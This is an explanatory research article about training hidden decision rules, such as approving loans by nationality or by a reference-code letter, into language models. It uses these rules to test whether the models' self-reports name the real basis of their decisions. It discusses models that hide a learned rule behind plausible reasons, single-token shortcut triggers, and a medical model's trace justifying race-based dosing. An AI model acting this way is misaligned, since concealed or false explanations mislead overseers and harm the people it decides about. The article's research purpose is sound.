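# Arbitrary Markers and Social Attributes as Hidden Decision Rules in Language Model Experiments

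## What a planted decision rule is and why the choice of attribute matters

A planted decision rule is a rule that researchers train into a language model through examples or rewards, without stating it, so that they know the basis of the model's decisions. For example, they might reward a model for approving every loan application from a Canadian and rejecting every one from an American, and then ask the model how it decides. The feature the rule depends on, here nationality, is called the hidden attribute. If the model cites income and job security instead of nationality, the researchers know that its answer does not match the rule they trained.

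Experiments of this kind test how far people can trust what a model says about its own decisions. Companies increasingly use language models for decisions about people, and one of the main proposals for supervising a model is to read its written reasoning. To test methods for detecting a behaviour, researchers deliberately give a model that behaviour. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

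The hidden attribute can be nearly anything in the input, from a meaningless code to an applicant's gender. This choice largely determines what researchers can conclude from a correct answer or the lack of one.

### Why researchers plant a rule

Suppose an ordinary model, with no planted rule, rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's expenses slightly exceed their income. The explanation may be true, or the decision may have depended on the applicant's age or on some unnoticed habit from training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalizes this problem. A model receives a prompt X and produces a decision Y and an explanation Z, while unobserved factors U (the make-up of the training data, the model's tendencies, and randomness in its output) affect both Y and Z. The model can therefore rely on a bias in U while Z offers a plausible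 justification, and a reader can't check whether Z is right without knowing the real reason for the decision.

In a counterfactual swap, researchers change only the hidden attribute, say from "Canadian" to "American", and check whether the decision changes. If it does, nationality had an influence. But a swap covers only attributes that somebody thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, even for their automated search for biases. A swap on one attribute also doesn't reveal what else went into the decision. With a planted rule, researchers know which attribute determines the labels because they pick it, label every training case by it, and let nothing else predict the label.

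Researchers planted decision rules before models could discuss their decisions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares salience methods, which score each word of an input by its importance to a classifier's output. Different methods can highlight different words in the same sentence. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that should fail once the data shift slightly. Normally nobody knows in advance which shortcut a classifier has learned, so the researchers inserted invented tokens into film reviews and online comments and made the label depend only on those tokens. A good salience method should then rank them first. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) sets a similar test in which the model itself has to state a rule in words,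 such as "contains the word 'lizard'".

Even when researchers plant a rule, how sure they can be that the model follows it depends on how thoroughly they test its behaviour. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model that classifies every test case correctly under the lizard rule could still be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appeared in the tests.

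### A loan officer with four possible rules

In an invented example, a model acts as a loan officer and answers each application with "approve" or "reject". Every application lists a reference code, a date, an annual income and a nationality. Researchers fill in these fields at random and independently of one another, so Canadians and Americans earn the same on average, and the reference code does not predict income or nationality. They then train four copies of the model, each on a different rule.

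| Field | Planted rule | Kind of attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reference code, such as TQ-418-K | Approve if the code ends in K, otherwise reject | Arbitrary marker |
| Date of application | Approve if the month appears in full ("14 March"), reject if it appears shortened ("14 Mar") | Arbitrary marker |
| Annual income | Approve if income is above $57,000, otherwise reject | Neutral attribute, relevant to the task |
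| Nationality | Approve Canadians, reject Americans | Socially salient attribute |

An arbitrary marker has no meaning for the task or for society. Choosing one takes some care. For example, a rule that separated month-first dates from day-first dates would hint at nationality, because writing the month first is an American habit. A neutral attribute is an ordinary, meaningful feature without social sensitivity, such as a car's fuel economy. Income is also a neutral attribute, and it is a legitimate factor in a loan decision. A socially salient attribute is one like nationality, gender or race, where a model has learned from its training both stereotypes about the groups and norms against judging people by them.

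All four rules are biases in the descriptive sense used by Arcuschin and colleagues, where an attribute of the input systematically shifts decisions. Only the nationality rule is also discrimination in the everyday sense. The loan officer follows the design of *Do models say what they learn?*, an experiment that trained a loan model on real attributes such as nationality and net income.

### Planting the rule and looking for a report

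The least invasive way to plant a rule is to put examples in the prompt. Researchers show the model several dozen applications with their decisions, then a new application to decide. This leaves the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. The weakness of this method is that the prompt contains the evidence for the rule, so a model that states the rule correctly may have inferred it from the examples, without any insight into how it reaches its own decisions.

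Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled cases, here hundreds or thousands of applications paired with the right decision. The model's weights change until its own decisions match. When it later judges a new application, the training examples are no longer in its prompt. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to give models preferences about condos, refrigerators and similar goods. Its training data contain choices but never the preferences behind them.

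In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and decision instead of learning from example answers supplied by researchers. A program scores the decision, and training makes the kind of text that led to a high score more likely. If writing "this code ends in K" helped the model reach the rewarded decision, training could make that sentence more likely too. But the score depends only on the decision, so a model that reaches the same decision after three sentences about household budgets gets the same score.

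The model can then report the rule in its reasoning trace or in a self-report. The reasoning trace is the text in which the model works through a case before deciding. The self-report is its answer when asked directly, apart from any decision, what its decisions depend on. Plunkett and colleagues keep the two apart by asking for the self-report in a separate conversation, so that the model cannot look back at its choices and infer the preference from them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement in which the experimenters insert a line of reasoning into the trace, let the model answer, and then ask in the same conversation why an expected item is missing from the answer.

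Omitting the rule from a reasoning trace matters less than omitting it from the answer to a direct question. A rule as simple as "approve if the code ends in K" needs no working out, so a model can apply it without mentioning it and fill the trace with other matters. But when the model is asked directly for the rule, an answer that leaves out the code fails to answer the question.

Researchers usually summarise self-reports or traces by their naming rate, the share that give the hidden attribute as a reason for the decision. Repeating that the applicant is a 40-year-old Canadian mentions nationality but does not give it as a reason. A trace that mentions nationality only to dismiss it is harder to classify. Arcuschin and colleagues count "not a factor" as putting the attribute into words, because they are looking for unspoken influences. Under the grading instructions in *Do models say what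 they learn?*, such a dismissal does not count as use of the attribute. This stricter standard seems right for a model that does decide by nationality, since the dismissal is false.

### How much of the rule a report contains

Reports also differ in how much they get right. The loan model's least complete report names only the attribute, such as "the reference code matters". A better report also gives the direction in which the attribute pushes the decision, such as "a code ending in K helps the applicant". A complete report states when the model approves and that nothing else counts, such as "I approve if the code ends in K and reject otherwise, whatever the income or nationality".

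Sherburn and colleagues test whether models can identify the full rule. One of their multiple-choice questions offers "contains the word 'lizard'" and "starts with the word 'lizard'", so a model that has identified only the important word cannot tell which is correct. In free answers, they also accept a rule that differs from the planted one if it predicts the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs. Plunkett and colleagues use a finer measure than whether a model can name the rule. Each of their planted preferences consists of five weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the goods on offer, and the model has to report a number for each. The number's sign gives the direction of the preference, and its size gives the strength.

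How hard each level is depends on the attribute. With two nationalities in the data, a model that has named nationality can guess the direction correctly half the time, and then it has most of the full rule. With income, anyone would expect a loan officer to favour higher earners, so the name and direction are almost trivial to guess and only the $57,000 threshold is informative. Researchers can change this by planting the reverse rule, under which low earners get the loan. Few people would think of the reference code at all, and a model that names it still has to find the one character that determines the decision. A naming rate of 50 per cent would therefore be a much more impressive result for the code than for income.

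### Two errors that a social attribute invites

A model may name a social attribute without having learned the rule. Its training text is full of articles on discrimination in lending and hiring, so when asked what might secretly drive a loan decision, it is likely to answer "nationality" or "race". A copy of the loan officer that was never trained on the rule could give the same answer, so researchers need to know the guess rate, which is how often such models name the attribute. The same problem affects models' self-descriptions in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) argue in *Strangers to Themselves* that when a model's account of itself agrees with its behaviour, the agreement may come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. To test for this, they asked the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

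Guessing can mislead even when the model did learn the rule. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) separates two properties of a self-report: faithfulness, meaning that the report matches the model's behaviour, and grounding, meaning that the report arises from the process it describes. It reserves the word "introspection" for reports that have both. If a model acting as a loan officer decides by nationality, but names nationality only because lending bias is a familiar subject, its report is faithful but not grounded. An arbitrary marker makes this kind of guess unlikely, because common knowledge doesn't suggest that loans depend on a final K. A model that reports this rule almost certainly learned it in training. Atkinson and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues get much the same protection with meaningful attributes by drawing the preferences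 at random. The model is as likely to have learned to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense doesn't help it guess which.

A model that never mentions the nationality rule may still be able to state it, but avoid doing so because it has also learned that nationality is an improper reason. Developers train chat models to be fair and inoffensive, and *Do models say what they learn?* raises the possibility that this training discourages them from reasoning openly about protected attributes. If a trace discusses only income, the text alone doesn't show whether the model couldn't state the rule or avoided stating it. When the rule uses the reference code instead, avoidance is a much less plausible explanation, because no norm forbids mentioning a code. Some pressure to avoid mentioning it probably remains, since "the code ended in K" is an embarrassing reason for a loan officer to give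 when asked to assess creditworthiness.

Withholding a known rule lowers the naming rate and guessing the rule raises it, so the two errors can offset each other. Suppose the model could state the nationality rule in 70 of 100 self-reports but withholds it in half of those 70. That leaves 35 reports that name nationality. If the model guesses nationality in 10 of the other 30, the naming rate is 45 per cent. A model that learned nothing and guesses nationality 45 per cent of the time has the same rate.

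### Whether a nonsense code says anything about real bias

The objection to always using arbitrary markers, such as the letter K or a nonsense code, is that the results may not carry over to social attributes. People worry about loan officers with hidden preferences for particular nationalities, races or genders.

If a model can report a decision rule based on the last character of a reference code, that result could be too encouraging. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this doubt about experiments with artificial cues, such as an inserted remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Such a cue is an explicit, external signal that a model can recognise and put into words, whereas a bias learned during ordinary training may lie deeper in the model and be harder to bring to the surface. If the model cannot report the code rule, that result could be too discouraging, because the model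 might only lack words for an odd feature. It has a rich concept of nationality and thousands of ready phrases for it, but has probably never had to describe the last character of a reference code.

Part of the objection also applies to planted rules about nationality. Such a rule decides every case, and the model learns it in a short burst of training. A bias in a deployed model may affect only a small share of decisions, mixed in with many legitimate considerations. Choosing a social attribute makes the subject of the rule realistic, but the rule's strength and origin are still artificial.

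Arbitrary markers have some counterparts outside the laboratory. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, note that training data can include quality labels, confidence labels or scores from an automatic grader, any of which may happen to predict the right answer. They attach such annotations to multiple-choice questions, in one version under the nonsense word "Florp", to test whether a model comes to rely on them. A loan model that had learned to follow a stray processing code would have a fault worth finding in its own right.

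Neutral attributes with a randomly chosen direction avoid several of these difficulties. Income and ceiling height have ordinary names, so a model has the words to describe the rule, and a rule that favours low earners or low ceilings is hard to guess. But no norm forbids a model to say that it prefers low ceilings. Researchers can test whether a model would conceal an improper reason only by using an attribute that it has cause to conceal.

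## Planting the rule and checking that the model follows it

Before researchers can judge a model's account of its rule, they need to know that the model follows that rule, because training doesn't guarantee it. A model may learn a different rule that fits the same examples, or it may learn the right one but lose the ability to explain anything. In both cases, its self-report will look wrong for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

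### From balanced data to counterfactual swaps

Researchers start by building training data in which only nationality predicts the loan decision, so they fill in the other fields independently of it. If Canadian applicants earned more on average, the model could get most training cases right from income alone. It might then correctly report "income" as its rule, and the researchers would mark that answer false. A quick test for such leaks is to train a simple classifier on every field except nationality. If it predicts the approvals better than chance, at least one of those fields contains information about the decision.

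Natural text is harder to balance than a form with four fields. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted rules about patients' gender, age and race in multiple-choice medical questions, each of which also has a medically correct answer. They generated the training cases so that the rule's answer was also medically correct in half of the cases with the hidden attribute. If the two answers had always matched, the model could have relied on medical knowledge and never learned the rule, but training it only on cases where they differed would have reduced its medical accuracy too much.

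After training, researchers test the model on held-out cases, which it has never seen. Good results rule out memorisation but not a leak, because held-out applications usually come from the same generator as the training data and contain the same unintended patterns. If a script printed an extra space in every Canadian application, the space will be in the test set too.

A counterfactual swap can expose the problem, because it changes "Canadian" to "American" and leaves the stray space where it was. Over many held-out applications, swaps give two figures:

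- The behaviour rate, r, is the share of cases with the attribute in which the model makes the decision that the rule requires. Here it is the share of Canadians whom the model approves.
- The counterfactual behaviour rate, r_c, is the share of matched cases without the attribute in which the model makes that same decision. Here it is the share of those applicants whom the model still approves when the form says "American".

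A model that follows the nationality rule perfectly has an r of 100 per cent and an r_c of 0. A model that approves everybody also has an r of 100 per cent, so a low r_c is needed to show that approval depends on being Canadian.

Intermediate values mean that the model follows the rule only in part. If r is 90 per cent and r_c is 30 per cent, nationality changes the decision in at least 60 of every 100 applications, and something else decides some of the others. If the model's explanation also cites income, that explanation may be correct. Researchers can check this by holding nationality fixed and changing the income, date and code, none of which should alter a decision under the planted rule.

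### Which of two features the model learns

When two features predict the labels equally well, the training data doesn't determine which one the model will use. That depends on which feature is easier for the model to learn, and therefore on the kind of attribute.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted GPT-3 models with 16 labelled examples in which two features always agreed. For instance, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every one labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on cases where the features disagreed, such as a positive restaurant review. When sentiment conflicted with the final punctuation mark, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 followed sentiment in 99.1 per cent of cases. It relied on the toxicity of an online comment rather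 than the race of the people mentioned in 50.9 per cent of cases, and rather than their gender or sexuality, which the researchers pooled, in 45.9 per cent. An even split is ambiguous, because a model that ignored both features and always answered "1" would also score 50 per cent on these balanced tests.

The difference was larger when Si and colleagues tried to steer the model. Replacing half of the examples with ones whose labels only punctuation could explain raised the model's use of punctuation only from 0.9 to 2.0 per cent. When they added a sentence to each example explaining the label by the punctuation mark, it reached 49.5 per cent. The same treatment raised the use of race from 49.1 to 92.6 per cent. Getting the model to use punctuation was therefore much harder than getting it to use race, at least in this version of GPT-3, with a few examples and a strong bias towards sentiment.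 Explanations also don't help to plant a hidden rule, because they state the rule.

Fine-tuning gives a different picture. In 2026, researchers measured the "feature strength" of 37 two-valued features of text. These ranged from language and tone to lying, and included inserted marks such as the random string "xq7#Kp2v". To set two features against each other, the researchers trained a classifier on, say, Spanish code against English prose, and tested it on Spanish prose and English code. If it put Spanish prose with Spanish code, it had learned language. They ran 663 pairs of features on the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, each with the correlation in both directions, and compared three classifiers:

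- a full fine-tune, in which the whole model learned to answer with a category label;
- a linear probe, meaning a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, here averaged over the passage;
- a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

For features A and B, let D(A, B) be the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A rather than B on the test passages. The researchers found that one number per feature was enough to predict it approximately:

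D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like the Elo rating in chess. If language has a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the difference of 5 gives predicted odds of about 148 to 1 that the classifier goes by language. When the researchers left out a pair and predicted its winner from the remaining pairs, they were right 92.4 per cent of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent for probes.

The ranking of features depended on the method, with probe and fine-tuning strengths correlating at only 0.63. For the probe, a feature's strength was close to how far it shifted the averaged activations. In fine-tuning, strength tracked the shift at the last token (0.85) better than the shift averaged over the passage (0.63), and inserted marks were much stronger than their effect on the activations suggested. The language of the passage and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters throughout, were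 among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

None of the 37 features was gender, race or nationality, so the experiments do not compare social attributes with arbitrary markers, but the results are relevant to planting either kind of rule. A model could easily learn an accidental correlate that runs through the whole text, such as dialect or register, instead of a single word stating nationality. When two features were roughly equally strong, about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs ended with the model giving nearly every input the same label. Counterexamples helped to break an unwanted correlation, and their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. The researchers put the chance that their overall account is correct at about 80 per cent.

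### A single token can take over

A model can base its answer on a meaningless mark even when the text contains all the evidence needed for the proper task. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They inserted a single date, such as 2014-09-25, at a random position in training texts from one class. They then put a date into each of 25,000 test texts.

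A model trained without the inserted dates put 14,003 of these 25,000 texts in class 0 and 10,997 in class 1. When the date accompanied class 0 in training, the model put 24,686 of them in class 0. When the date accompanied class 1, it put 24,488 in class 1. Dates, country names and HTML tags all did similar damage, and the position of the token made little difference.

This helps researchers who want to plant a rule on a reference code, since a model can learn a marker that has no meaning. But when they want to plant a rule on nationality, the model could instead learn a rule based on any stray token that goes with "Canadian" in the training file. The result for country names also raises the possibility that a loan model has learned only the string "Canadian", not the idea of being from Canada. One way to check is to write "citizen of Canada" or "born in Toronto" in the test applications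 and see whether r falls.

Models don't always learn a strong correlation in their training data, however. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes on maths, document questions and instruction-following. They built irrelevant patterns into 10 or 90 per cent of the data, for example by making correct answers contain a date. Moving from 10 to 90 per cent lowered accuracy in some settings and left it unchanged or slightly higher in others, depending on the task and the training method. Accuracy is only an indirect sign of whether a model learned the pattern, since it could add pointless dates and still answer correctly. But these uneven results are a reason to run swaps on every trained copy, even when an earlier copy learned the rule from the same recipe.

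### When the attribute is a social group

Before a rule is planted, a model may well favour one nationality, though it has no preference about reference codes that end in K. Suppose it approves 55 per cent of Canadians and 48 per cent of otherwise identical Americans. Training it to favour Canadians would widen an existing seven-point gap, while training it to favour Americans would first have to close that gap. The same amount of training could therefore leave one copy following its rule more closely than the other. If the pro-Canadian copy's explanations later mention nationality, they might describe the original preference rather than the planted rule.

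Researchers can deal with this by measuring r and r_c on the untrained model and by planting the rule in opposite directions in separate copies. When the rule uses nationality, the second copy shows how much of the result comes from the planted rule. It adds little when the rule uses the code (approve unless the code ends in K).

Researchers also have to decide how the application will reveal the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues in 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. A prompt could state the user's identity, give a first name, use African American English, or include an earlier conversation with a user from the group. They tested how strongly each cue signals race by asking three models to infer the user's race from prompts with a cue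 for a Black user.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B infers "Black" | GPT-5.2 infers "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (range over lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The third model, OLMo2-7B, recognised 65.1 per cent of stated identities and took the user to be White for essentially all other cues.

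These figures matter for any rule planted through names. Suppose researchers label each application by the race that a first name suggests, but the model doesn't associate most of those names with any race. It can still learn the labels by memorising a few dozen names, and a self-report that doesn't mention race would then be accurate. Memorisation shows up as a drop in r when the test applications use names from the same group that were not in the training data.

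A cue can change a model's decisions even when the model doesn't infer race from it. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. Changing the dialect rewrites the whole request, and a name can also suggest social class, so swapping either changes more than the group. For a planted rule, the safest choice is an explicit field such as "Nationality: Canadian", because researchers can change it without changing anything else. It is less realistic than a name, but if the model then fails to report the rule, it is much less likely that the model didn't recognise the group.

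### Damage to the model's explanations

A model can pass every swap test and still be a poor subject for questions about its rule. Wang and colleagues surveyed eleven earlier projects that trained model organisms. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues propose comparing each trained model with its original on three criteria.

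**Installation** covers r and r_c. **Capability** covers general knowledge, accuracy in the relevant field, and the quality of ordinary chat replies, graded by another model. **Naturalness** covers the model's reasoning traces and its activations. To score the traces, a judge model is given solutions to maths problems by both versions of the model and predicts which version wrote a new one. If the judge is right with probability d, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. A judge at chance (d = 0.5) gives a score of 1, and a judge that is right 77 per cent of the time gives 0.46. For activations, the researchers subtract the original model's average activations on unrelated web text from the trained model's, and check whether the difference decodes into words about the planted behaviour.

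The researchers applied these tests to 80 models from Pando, a public collection with planted rules for buying cars. Pando's developers had trained these models to answer only "yes" or "no". Chat quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and trace naturalness to 46.7 per cent. When the researchers asked one model to explain a purchase decision, it gave no reasons. Training had left it unable to produce an explanation, which somebody studying self-reports might mistake for concealment or a lack of self-knowledge.

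The training method accounted for much of the difference. The Pando models had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a target answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with DPO until each followed its rule in at least 95 per cent of held-out cases. The judge had identified the traces of the released models about 77 per cent of the time, but it identified those of the retrained models 53 to 58 per cent of the time.

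Their other remedy is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

At q = 1 the model keeps everything it learned, and at q = 0 it returns to its original state. In one of their medical models, the planted behaviour was almost unchanged down to q = 0.8 and fell below the researchers' threshold only at 0.6 or less, while medical accuracy recovered as q decreased. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training, a common precaution, made the traces less natural in all six comparisons on the medical models, because the models learned the chat data's formatting.

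### Three planted rules in medicine

Wang and colleagues planted three rules in Llama-3.1 8B. Under the gender rule, the model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Under the age rule, it picks the most aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28. Under the race rule, it prefers a low-intensity drug or dose for Asian patients. Each training set had 1,500 cases with the attribute and 500 matched cases without it. In the matched cases, the model had to give the original answer. Training covered only the choice of answer, so the model's reasoning traces at test time followed the original model's patterns.

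The researchers trained hundreds of versions with different methods and settings, and kept those that met a minimum r and a maximum r_c.

| Planted rule | r / r_c before training | Required r / r_c | Versions that passed | Naming rate in reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4% / 2% | at least 75% / at most 5% | 59 of 162 | 44% |
| Age | 30% / 23% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 43 of 279 | 9% |
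| Race | 26% / 24% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 61 of 162 | 79% |

Only 163 of 603 versions passed, though some of those that failed were blends weighted heavily towards the original model. The DPO versions were trained with an additional term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. When the researchers left this term out in a separate comparison, training failed in several ways. For the race rule, 70 per cent of the answers were unreadable, as many models repeated one token or stopped after a few words. With gentler settings, the models wrote readable text but didn't learn the rule. Some versions trained on the gender rule learned to diagnose arthritis but sometimes diagnosed it in men as well. These failures largely disappeared when the term was included.

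The researchers then gave each of the 163 models to an auditor, another language model that had to find out whether the medical model was biased and how. The auditor started with ten sample answers and could ask the medical model more questions. The samples were about equally accurate with and without the attribute, so the auditor couldn't find the bias by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. A judge compared the auditor's conclusion with the true rule and scored it from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on race and worst on age, the same order as the naming rates. Across models, the naming rate correlated with the auditor's score at 0.79, which suggests that the auditor succeeded largely by reading what the models wrote.

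The gap between race and age is surprising because one might expect a chat model to be most guarded about race. Part of the low figure for age could be due to traces that were accurate in leaving age out. A version that barely passed, with an r of 60 per cent and an r_c of 30 per cent, would have given about half of its aggressive answers even if the patients had been older. But the race versions had to meet the same thresholds, so this can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that medical exam questions routinely give an age but seldom a race, so the researchers had to insert race into the text, where it may stand out. The model can also justify using race on respectable medical grounds. In one trace, it reasoned that genetic differences could affect how an Asian patient metabolises the drug.

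All three tools that used the model's internals improved the audit on race. On age, one of them, which pushes the model's activations in an "honest" direction, lowered the average score by 0.21. In one case the altered model mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the question, and the auditor pursued a theory about lithium and never tested age.

Damage from training was also correlated with what the auditor could find, but not always in the same direction. Race versions that kept more of their medical accuracy named race more often (a correlation of 0.34). Gender versions with better chat quality were harder to audit (−0.37). Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused these differences. Still, researchers can't correct a damaged model's naming rate by assuming that an intact model's rate would be higher.

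### Checks to run before asking for the rule

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Predict the labels from every field except the hidden attribute | A simple classifier beats chance, so another field leaks the answer |
| Measure r and r_c on the untrained model | The two already differ, so the model has a lean of its own |
| Measure r on held-out cases | r is close to the untrained model's, so the rule did not take hold |
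| Swap the attribute | r_c is nearly as high as r, so the model makes the same decision for everyone |
| Change the other fields and keep the attribute | Decisions change, so the model also uses something else |
| Express the attribute in new words or with unseen names | r drops, so the model has learned particular strings |
| Read a sample of raw answers | Loops, blanks or broken text, so a low r may reflect damage |
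| Ask for an explanation of an unrelated choice | One word or no reasons, so silence about the planted rule tells nothing |

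## Measuring how often a model would name the attribute without having learned the rule

Once a loan model follows the nationality rule and can still explain itself, researchers can ask it how it decides. If it answers "nationality", they need to know how often it would have given that answer without having learned the rule. Psychologists faced the same problem with people in the 1970s and solved it by asking someone who had not made the decision the same question.

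### Comparing people's reports with observers' predictions

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain a choice often rely on a general theory of what influences people rather than a memory of how they chose. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. When the researchers asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

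A person can also reach the right answer from a general theory. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may be correct, but they could have reached that answer by considering why people enjoy parties. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the predictions of observers who have read a general description of the situation.

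Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis centre counsellor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

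| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). People generally know that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, the readers and the observers made much the same mistakes. A loan model that names nationality could, like the readers who rated intelligence, be giving a correct report that anybody could have produced.

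Smith and Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and had used some inappropriate statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalyzed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. The correlations in the table are also imprecise, because each compares averages for only five details. These averages hide individual differences, so if one reader liked the applicant more for spilling coffee and correctly said so, the group's average would not show it.

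Research on the observer comparison then stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, attributed this to the difficulty of separating the influences on a report. They instead asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly switched the photographs. People noticed only 27.5 per cent of the switches. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers compared 163 of these explanations with 228 given when no switch had occurred and found very few differences in wording. The detail or confidence of a report therefore seems unlikely to show whether its author knows the real reason.

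A later comparison with observers found evidence that people have some self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then report how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. The researchers estimated each person's actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes and 0.57 for films. Each observer saw all of one decider's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights, but the deciders' average correlation was still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

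Morris and colleagues gave their observers far more information than Nisbett and Bellows did, and scored each person against that person's own weights. Experiments with planted rules can do both, because researchers know the rule of each trained copy and can choose exactly what the control model has seen.

### Four control models and the guesses they catch

For language models, a control model takes the place of the observer. It answers the same questions, and the guess rate is how often it names the attribute. Researchers can choose from four main types of control model, each of which measures a different kind of guess.

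| Control model | Kind of guess it catches |
|---|---|
| The untrained original | The model names nationality because it has read about discrimination in lending |
| A copy trained on the same applications with random labels | The model names nationality because it has seen that field in every application, or because fine-tuning has changed how it answers questions |
| A copy trained on another rule | The model has picked up that it follows some narrow rule, and names the most notorious candidate |
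| A different model | The question, or the decisions shown with it, contain enough information for an outsider to work out the rule |

The original model, before fine-tuning, is the easiest comparison to use, but the rule is not its only difference from the trained model. It was not trained on the loan forms, so it may not mention a reference code unless the question lists the fields. Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers shorter. An original model that gives ten possible reasons will mention nationality more often than a trained copy that gives one, even if neither has learned the rule.

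A copy trained on random labels gets the same forms and the same amount of training. But random labels contain no rule to learn, so the copy can only memorise cases or fail to fit them, and this may damage it in ways that a learnable rule would not. Researchers should check its ability to explain unrelated choices, as they do for the other copies.

Randomising labels has already overturned one apparent case of introspection. In the original experiment, a simple classifier sorted inputs by the model's internal activations, and the model had to predict the resulting labels. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeated this after shuffling the labels used to train the classifier. The new classifier still picked out a definite direction in the activations, so a model able to read its own activations could in principle have predicted the new labels. But the model's accuracy fell almost to the level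 of always giving the more common label. In the original experiment, it had probably relied on the meaning of the inputs, which anyone could read.

A copy trained on another rule, such as the income threshold, is usually the closest match, because it has seen the same forms and learned an equally definite rule with different content. Training on any rigid rule might make a model more likely to describe itself as biased, and so to answer "nationality". Both copies would then give that answer more often than the untrained original, and comparing either one with the original would make a guess look like knowledge of the rule. The other rule must not be correlated with nationality, or the control will have learned part of the rule under test.

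Using an entirely different model is riskier, because two models' guesses can differ for many reasons. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Whether this shows privileged self-knowledge is disputed, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and similar models are better at predicting one another.

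*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) separated the two explanations. It measured the grammatical preferences of 21 open models both by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to two nearly identical sentences and by asking the model which sentence was better. It then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. The correlation was higher between more similar models, some of which differed only in the random starting point of their training. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities any better than this similarity would predict.

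Researchers who plant rules can avoid most of this problem, because copies of one original are similar by construction. A different model is more useful as an informed observer, like those of Morris and colleagues. If the trained model can see twenty of its own loan decisions when it answers, researchers can show the same twenty to another model. If that model also names nationality, the rule can be inferred from the decisions alone.

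### Preferences that nobody could guess

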